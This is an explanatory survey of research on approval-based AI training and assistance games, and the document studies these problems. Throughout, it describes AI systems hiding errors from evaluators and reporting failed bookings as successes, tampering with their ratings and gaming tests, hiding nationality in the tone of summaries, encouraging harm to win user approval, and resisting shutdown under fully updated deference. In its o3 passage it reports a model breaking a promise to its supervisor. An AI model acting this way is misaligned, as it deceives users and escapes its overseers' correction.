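In the examples so far, the person knows what she is rating. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when she doesn't. It analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, in which people compare pairs of results and the system learns a reward that explains their choices. In the paper's model, the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to choose whatever seems better given that belief.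 The standard method assumes that she saw everything, so it learns how good the agent's behaviour looks to her.

For any policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions,

how good it looks = how good it is + overestimate − underestimate.

The last two terms are the average amounts by which the evaluator rates results too high and too low. If training finds the policy that looks best, and that policy is worse than the truly best one, it must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate, since nothing else could make up the difference. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real value to make its work look better. They prove that at least one of them must occur, provided the same events always produce the same observations.

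In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody repairs it. Installing normally is then worth 1 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0. But a hidden failure leaves an empty log, and the evaluator may think the assistant never tried, which would be worth 0. If she sees only a 10 percent chance that an empty log conceals a failure, she values that log at −0.6. Hiding errors then looks worth 2.7 on average, so training favours it. It would stop looking better than normal installation only if she put that chance at two thirds or more.

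A user's suspicion can cause overjustification instead. Suppose the installation always succeeds and is worth 6 to her, but the normal log stays empty. A long log would show her that it succeeded, but the time spent reading it would reduce that value by 2. If she thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that an empty log means success, she values the installation with the empty log at 0.6 and the one with the long log at 4. The assistant learns to produce the long log, although she would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

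In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in which the evaluator's extra error must be at least as large as the true value lost. They also train a monitor to expose deception that the evaluator would miss.

A system that knew exactly what the evaluator believed could interpret her feedback better, but sometimes the feedback still wouldn't determine the reward. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors. Her choices therefore reveal only an average of the values of these two cases, and a reward that strongly favours hiding can fit them perfectly. In the example with the long log, the feedback does determine the reward. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases. A learner that allowed for the evaluator's limited view found the best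 policy in three of them, one by luck, while the standard method found it in none. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the approach by modelling the concepts an evaluator uses and which features she believes the AI's behaviour has.

Lang and colleagues also point out that the problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, even if she observed nothing. Someone who rates the plan "install the program and hide any errors" in advance is closer to this position than someone who reads the log afterwards, which favours forecast approval over received approval. However, the evaluator needs a complete description of the plan, and the assistant may be the only one who can supply it.

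### When the person and the agent each know something

Limited information also affects agents that maximise the person's real reward. The original off-switch game assumed that the person knew everything the assistant knew. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption and found that an assistant may do best to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

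In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows which operating system she has, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should allow the code only on the new system, which earns them 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then also knows from a request that the code is new, and they earn 1.75.

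Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to ask the person if it observes everything she observes. An assistant that knows only part of what she knows may ask less often when she becomes better informed. An approval-directed assistant would run the old code without asking only if she would approve of that. If she insisted on being asked every time, the payoff for her and the assistant would be 0.75 lower.

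Even an assistant that shares a person's goals may have reason to hide information from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) identify three such reasons in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. Hiding information can send a signal when the assistant has no better way to communicate, test what the person prefers, or keep her from making a mistake. To illustrate the third, suppose option A is better than option B by either 3 or 7, with equal odds, and she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If she knows only the average difference of 5, she picks A 99.3 percent of the time and gains about 4.97 on average compared with always picking B. If the assistant reveals the exact difference, she picks A only 95 percent of the time when it is 3, and her average gain falls to about 4.93. A is better in both cases, so on average the information only adds mistakes. Emmons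 and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies an agent that knows about a danger its supervisor can't see. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. It can go ahead or ask the operator, who can allow the action or stop it. The action is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is failing. The robot's sensors can detect a failing bracket, but she can't see it and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of one. She therefore expects the action to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and would allow it.

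Asking carries a penalty of 100. If the operator treats a request as a formality, she would allow the action anyway, so the robot gains nothing by asking. It goes ahead even when it has detected a failing bracket, with a 70 percent chance that the whole stack falls into the aisle. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a failing bracket, she stops it whenever it asks.

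The robot doesn't know whether the operator would want to stop. Under the shared understanding, asking is worthwhile if there is more than about a 12 percent chance (100/840) that she would. Her estimate of how likely the bracket was to fail no longer affects whether the robot should ask. If she ignores requests, that estimate matters a great deal, because she intervenes only when she puts the danger above about 34 percent.

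The failure depends partly on the robot's limited options, since a robot that could cancel the action itself might not need to ask. The failure may also lessen over repeated interactions, because the operator learns from accidents and a request she ignores can make her more careful later. Tong proves that this learning can make regular asking better than never asking, but does not determine the best long-run strategy.

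The warehouse example also shows that forecast approval depends on what the operator is assumed to know. With her current knowledge, she would approve of the action because she expects it to be worth 49. If she knew about the bracket, she would expect −840 and disapprove. A robot that acts on a forecast of her current approval goes ahead and causes the accident, even if the forecast is accurate.

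### Fully updated deference

An agent that maximises expected reward lets a person stop it because she has information about the reward that it lacks. Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* that this reason no longer applies once the agent has learned all it can from her.

Suppose an AI thinks that people want either paperclips or staples, with equal odds. Making the right item is worth 100 and making the wrong one is worth 0. If the AI shuts down, people will make the right item themselves, less efficiently, which is worth 60. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing, which is worth 50 on average. But the AI could also avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which item they want, and then make it, which is worth almost 100. If the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

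This would be fine if the AI ended up with the right goal, but its prior, or its rule for learning from people, might lead it to a wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has good reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but nothing they say will change its goal of making paperclips.

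Russell replied there that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its prior had ruled out everything else. He added that if the prior excluded people's true values but included something 0.1 percent different, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had. Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to be certain. It stops learning when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, then maximises an average over the remaining possibilities. He thinks this average would be far from what people value under any learning rule anyone can now write down. They disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

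Ivan Vendrov argued that this problem is not specific to agents that are uncertain about reward. An AI that refuses shutdown helps people if it is right that shutdown would be worse for them. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, and Vendrov expected more capable systems to have fewer false beliefs. He thought the real difficulties were bad priors and the effort of keeping beliefs accurate while competing with systems that don't do so. One reader objected that the prior also determines what the AI counts as a mistake, so a more capable AI would not necessarily notice the error.

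Christiano said that many researchers want correctable AI because they don't expect to find a learning procedure that gives the right answer even with unlimited data. For them, Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty about reward doesn't avoid that problem. Christiano allowed that uncertainty could still help if it will be a long time before the AI has nothing left to learn. He also thought that an AI might plausibly learn that people want to be able to correct it, but he wasn't convinced that uncertainty would then be solving the main problem. Vendrov largely agreed.

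Forecast approval avoids part of the argument. In the stop case, the assistant stops because it expects her to rate stopping 0.9. Learning more about her doesn't weaken that reason, since an assistant that knew her perfectly would make the same forecast with more confidence.

The difficulty returns if the assistant forecasts what she would say after a week spent considering all its evidence. If its posterior is right and she cares only about results, she would decide that her order was a mistake and rate continuing above obeying it. That week could also raise her rating of the unfamiliar action from 0.4 to 0.9. Forecasting a better-informed overseer's ratings lets the assistant use more of what it knows, but may also remove its reason to obey the person actually giving the orders.

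An overseer might still want a confident assistant to obey her order to stop, because she can't check its evidence when she gives the order, and an assistant with a wrong model of her would be just as confident. Suppose stopping is worth 0, and continuing is worth 2 if the assistant's model is right and −20 if it is wrong. Stopping is then better whenever the chance of a wrong model is above 1 in 11. The overseer can rate obedience highly for this reason, even if the assistant can't make the calculation itself because its prior rules out that kind of error. Designers can partly test whether the assistant has learned that she values obedience by ordering it to stop when little is at stake, although it may behave differently when stopping would mean giving up more.

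## What trained systems do when they are rewarded by approval

The four objectives describe ideal agents, which have a stated goal and plan perfectly for it. Engineers can't write such a goal into a neural network. They reward the network during training, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, and then have to test what it has learned.

### Rating an action the agent doesn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied agents that can interfere with their own ratings. Suppose an assistant can either do its work, which its supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which she rates 0. Pressing the button also adds 10 to whatever rating the system records at that moment. If the assistant learns from the recorded ratings of its own actions, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so it learns to press the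 button.

Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, called the query *k*. Training then changes only how likely the agent is to choose *k*:

new φ = φ + α × *d* × ∇ log P(*k* | *s*).

Here φ is the network's internal settings, *s* is the situation, *d* is the recorded rating and α is the size of the adjustment. The last term is the direction of change in φ that makes *k* more likely. If the assistant presses the button with probability *p*, the average recorded rating is 1 + 10*p* for a query about working and 10*p* for a query about the button. The average for working is higher by 1 for every value of *p*, so the assistant learns to work.

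The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally:

recorded rating = true rating + *c*,

where *c* can depend on the situation but not on the query. Suppose instead that the button adds 10 only to ratings of button-pressing. The average rating for the button is still 10*p*, but the rating for working stays at 1, so the button wins once the assistant presses it more than a tenth of the time. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, though they suspect that the method can still work if such actions are rare enough. They also assume that the supervisor's ratings are accurate, which is harder to achieve when she has to imagine the effects of an action nobody takes.

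They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can change its rating by pushing a block. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10. The approval came from a network that had already been trained on the task with the true rewards and had no built-in penalty for tampering.

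| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of its own actions (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of its own actions (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
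| Ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The formula above describes policy gradient, while Q-learning estimates the value of each action. The last agent had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6 percent probably comes from accidental bumps.

The approval agents learned from one step at a time, and with Q-learning this alone cut tampering from 78 to 26 percent before decoupling. They threw a block if they happened to pass it, but didn't go looking for blocks to move. Decoupling then cut tampering to 12 percent. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, which let it tamper without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

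Uesato and colleagues point out that decoupled approval, unlike assistance games, doesn't need reliable estimates of uncertainty, which neural networks struggle to provide. But it protects only the training process. An ideal agent optimizing for high recorded ratings would still press the button, because doing so adds 10 to every query's rating.

### Learning from one step at a time

The training method in *MONA*, developed at Google DeepMind, also rewards each step separately. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods give an action credit for different things:

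- ordinary reinforcement learning: its immediate reward plus the expected later rewards;
- MONA: its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful she expects the action to be later.

The overseer has to judge the action without seeing its results. This is close to forecast approval, except that the overseer does the forecasting and the agent learns from her judgement. An agent trained this way gains nothing from preparing a later trick unless the overseer thinks the first step is a good idea. The paper proves that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the present rating, for instance by making a bad action look promising.

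The researchers compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to act like a bad programmer at first, so that training had room to improve it.

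In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

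The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but raised doubts about an English teacher with the same finances. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its decisions. The researchers once accidentally rewarded the ordinary model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They think it already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

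The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with one box, pushing in another, and then pushing in the first. The researchers calculated approval from how well an agent behaving as intended would do after each move. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the agent to block the camera, while MONA led it to behave as intended, even when MONA training started from a policy that always cheated. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task, but it could still do well without cheating if they chose the right planning length.

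The protection failed when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers tried rating each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the tone influenced the copy too. An accurate prediction of a summary's eventual score can therefore reward a trick that an overseer's opinion of the summary would not.

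MONA's main drawback is the one Christiano accepted for approval-directed agents, which can't use a good move that their overseer fails to recognise. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned the most famous move played by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts at first took for a mistake. But it can still outperform people. The paper proves that if approval matches the results a skilled person could expect after each action, the agent does at least as well as that person would.

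MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the answers to the tests. The paper didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time, on the grounds that their mistakes were easier to detect and less dangerous.

The proof about incentives applies directly to an ideal agent that maximises the one-step score. A trained network may not do exactly that, and the paper acknowledges that such a network could still pursue longer plans for reasons its training didn't directly reward.

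### Replacing exact approval with a prediction

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could calculate approval exactly because they knew the right behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this calculation with a learned prediction. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of moves. One estimated the probability that a move was part of the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it was part of cheating. The agent's reward was the first probability minus the second, so a move with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 earned 0.5.

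Of these experiments, this one comes closest to having an agent act on forecast approval. The table compares Heath's best run with results the MONA researchers had released.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with exact approval | MONA with learned approval (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

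Heath varied the number of examples (512 or 2,048), how far ahead the agent planned (one step or four), the adjustment of the predicted probabilities, and training length (768 to 3,072 steps). The strong tendency to cheat did not return in any run with learned approval. The best run used 512 examples and an agent that planned one step ahead.

The absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The best run's average true score was −0.363, while an agent that achieved nothing in the 50 steps allowed would score −0.5. An agent this poorly trained would rarely manage to block the camera and push in two boxes, whatever its reward. Heath acknowledges this and adds that most settings had only one run, and that longer training might either improve performance or increase cheating.

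One of the classifiers also learned from examples of cheating, which a real overseer might lack because MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise cheating. So even a long run without cheating wouldn't show that a predictor of an ordinary person's approval would work as well.

These runs also don't test Carey's worry that an agent searching for the highest predicted rating will choose actions the predictor has overrated. Testing it would take an agent good enough at the task to find those actions. Heath's agent also treated the prediction as its reward and had no way to ask for a real rating. An ideal Bayesian agent would track its uncertainty about the overseer's opinion and could learn more about that opinion.

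### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval their replies received. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and further training made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings tested.

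| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | Why users approved |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Encourage drug use, theft or violence | They already wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with extreme views | They already wanted agreement |
| Booking a trip | Say that a failed booking had worked, or discourage the trip | They couldn't see that the booking had failed |
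| Advice about a risky choice | Leave out the dangers | They made the choice, enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards |

Only the last setting clearly shows a chatbot gaining by changing what happens to the person before she rates it. In the first two, an agent that maximised forecast approval would probably give the same harmful replies, because these users would have approved of them in advance. In the booking example, a forecast of what the user would say if she knew about the failure would remove the reason to lie. The experiment is therefore evidence against trusting users' ratings in general, and only part of it concerns the extra incentives created by collecting ratings later.

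Learning from one step at a time wouldn't solve this either, because the conversations had only one or two turns and a single flattering reply was often enough to earn a thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and didn't produce much more harmful behaviour.

In one version of the therapy setting, where only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot also learned to recognise those users from their descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

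The researchers then tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but it learned instead to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

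Williams and colleagues also asked one of the trained models to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning usually presented harmful encouragement as good for the user, even when the user's description made that implausible. Williams and colleagues are cautious about treating this as the real cause of the model's behaviour, since a model's written reasoning may not match how it reaches its answer.

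All of these users were simulated, and the researchers chose which replies the users would reward. The researchers also call the risky-choice setting unrealistic. The results show what training can do if some users rate this way, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which Wen and colleagues, working with real people, found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince evaluators that its wrong answers are right.

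The results apply to systems that maximise feedback, not to an ideal agent in an assistance game, which would treat a thumbs-up only as evidence of what the user wants. If the agent knew that a user approves of anything encouraging, it would learn almost nothing from her thumbs-up.

### Changing an answer when the user objects

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested whether sycophancy gets worse when a model has several chances to reconsider, as AI agents often do.

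Jittham had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine, as half of them were. Jittham either took the first answer, asked "Are you sure?", contradicted the answer, or had the model list arguments on both sides before deciding. Asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4 and 11 percent of answers, and contradicting the model changed between 15.5 and 34 percent. All six models became less accurate when contradicted, and their average accuracy fell from 60.4 to 54.2 percent.

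The simulated user contradicted every answer, right or wrong, and the models changed about a quarter of their answers on average. A model that is right 60 percent of the time would lose about 5 points of accuracy by changing a random quarter of its answers, so simply giving in would explain most of the drop.

The paper's figures are not fully consistent. In the paper, 19.4 percent of answers changed from right to wrong and 6.1 percent from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy by about 13 points unless the first answers in that condition were unusually accurate. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

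Changing an answer is sometimes right. An ideal Bayesian agent that is 60 percent sure of its answer should switch if it thinks the user is independently right more than 60 percent of the time. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so in this experiment a user's objection should rarely be enough to justify switching. Jittham suspects that training on human ratings taught the models to agree, but the experiment didn't train any models, so it can't test this. The experiment also gave the models no tools or long tasks, and the models are now old.

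### Siding with the grader

A model that tries to do what users want and a model that tries to satisfy its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Inferring a person's reward from her behaviour poses the same problem. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguished the two possibilities by changing what models believe.

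They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped these preferences. The researchers then measured

gap = rate of the style when only the grader wants it − rate when only users want it.

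A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over the other one. The documents had to describe both preferences because, in early tests, a model trained on only one party's preference often attributed it to the others too.

The team first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. But the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did.

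They then studied four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. The measure covered three coding styles on 14 tests and compared how much the models sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. On average, the models sided more with the grader as training continued, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

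Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. In each case, the documents described leaders who wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
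|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw the documents, so the largest change was the fall to 9 percent. This fall happened even though the documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. The model became more honest because it predicted that the grader would reward honesty. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify a report, had similar results.

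In one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that the grader only runs tests on the code, and it made the promise and used the tool anyway.

Models that had learned to exploit flaws in their rewards sided with the grader more strongly. In a simple coding test, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

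The late version of o3 behaved somewhat like an agent that maximises the approval it forecasts, since changing its forecast of the grader's verdict changed what it did. But nobody had designed it to do this, and its grader was an automated program, unlike Christiano's overseer, who thinks about each action for hours. The experiment also can't show whether the model pursued high scores for their own sake or to protect some other goal.

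An ideal agent in an assistance game should side with the users in the coding-style test. The grader's taste is normally some evidence of what users want, but here the documents state the users' preference directly. The o3 versions often sided with the grader instead, so training a network with rewards doesn't reliably produce an agent that treats rewards as evidence of what users want. This result doesn't count against the ideal agent. It also doesn't show how often the released o3 sided with its grader, because the tested versions had no safety training.
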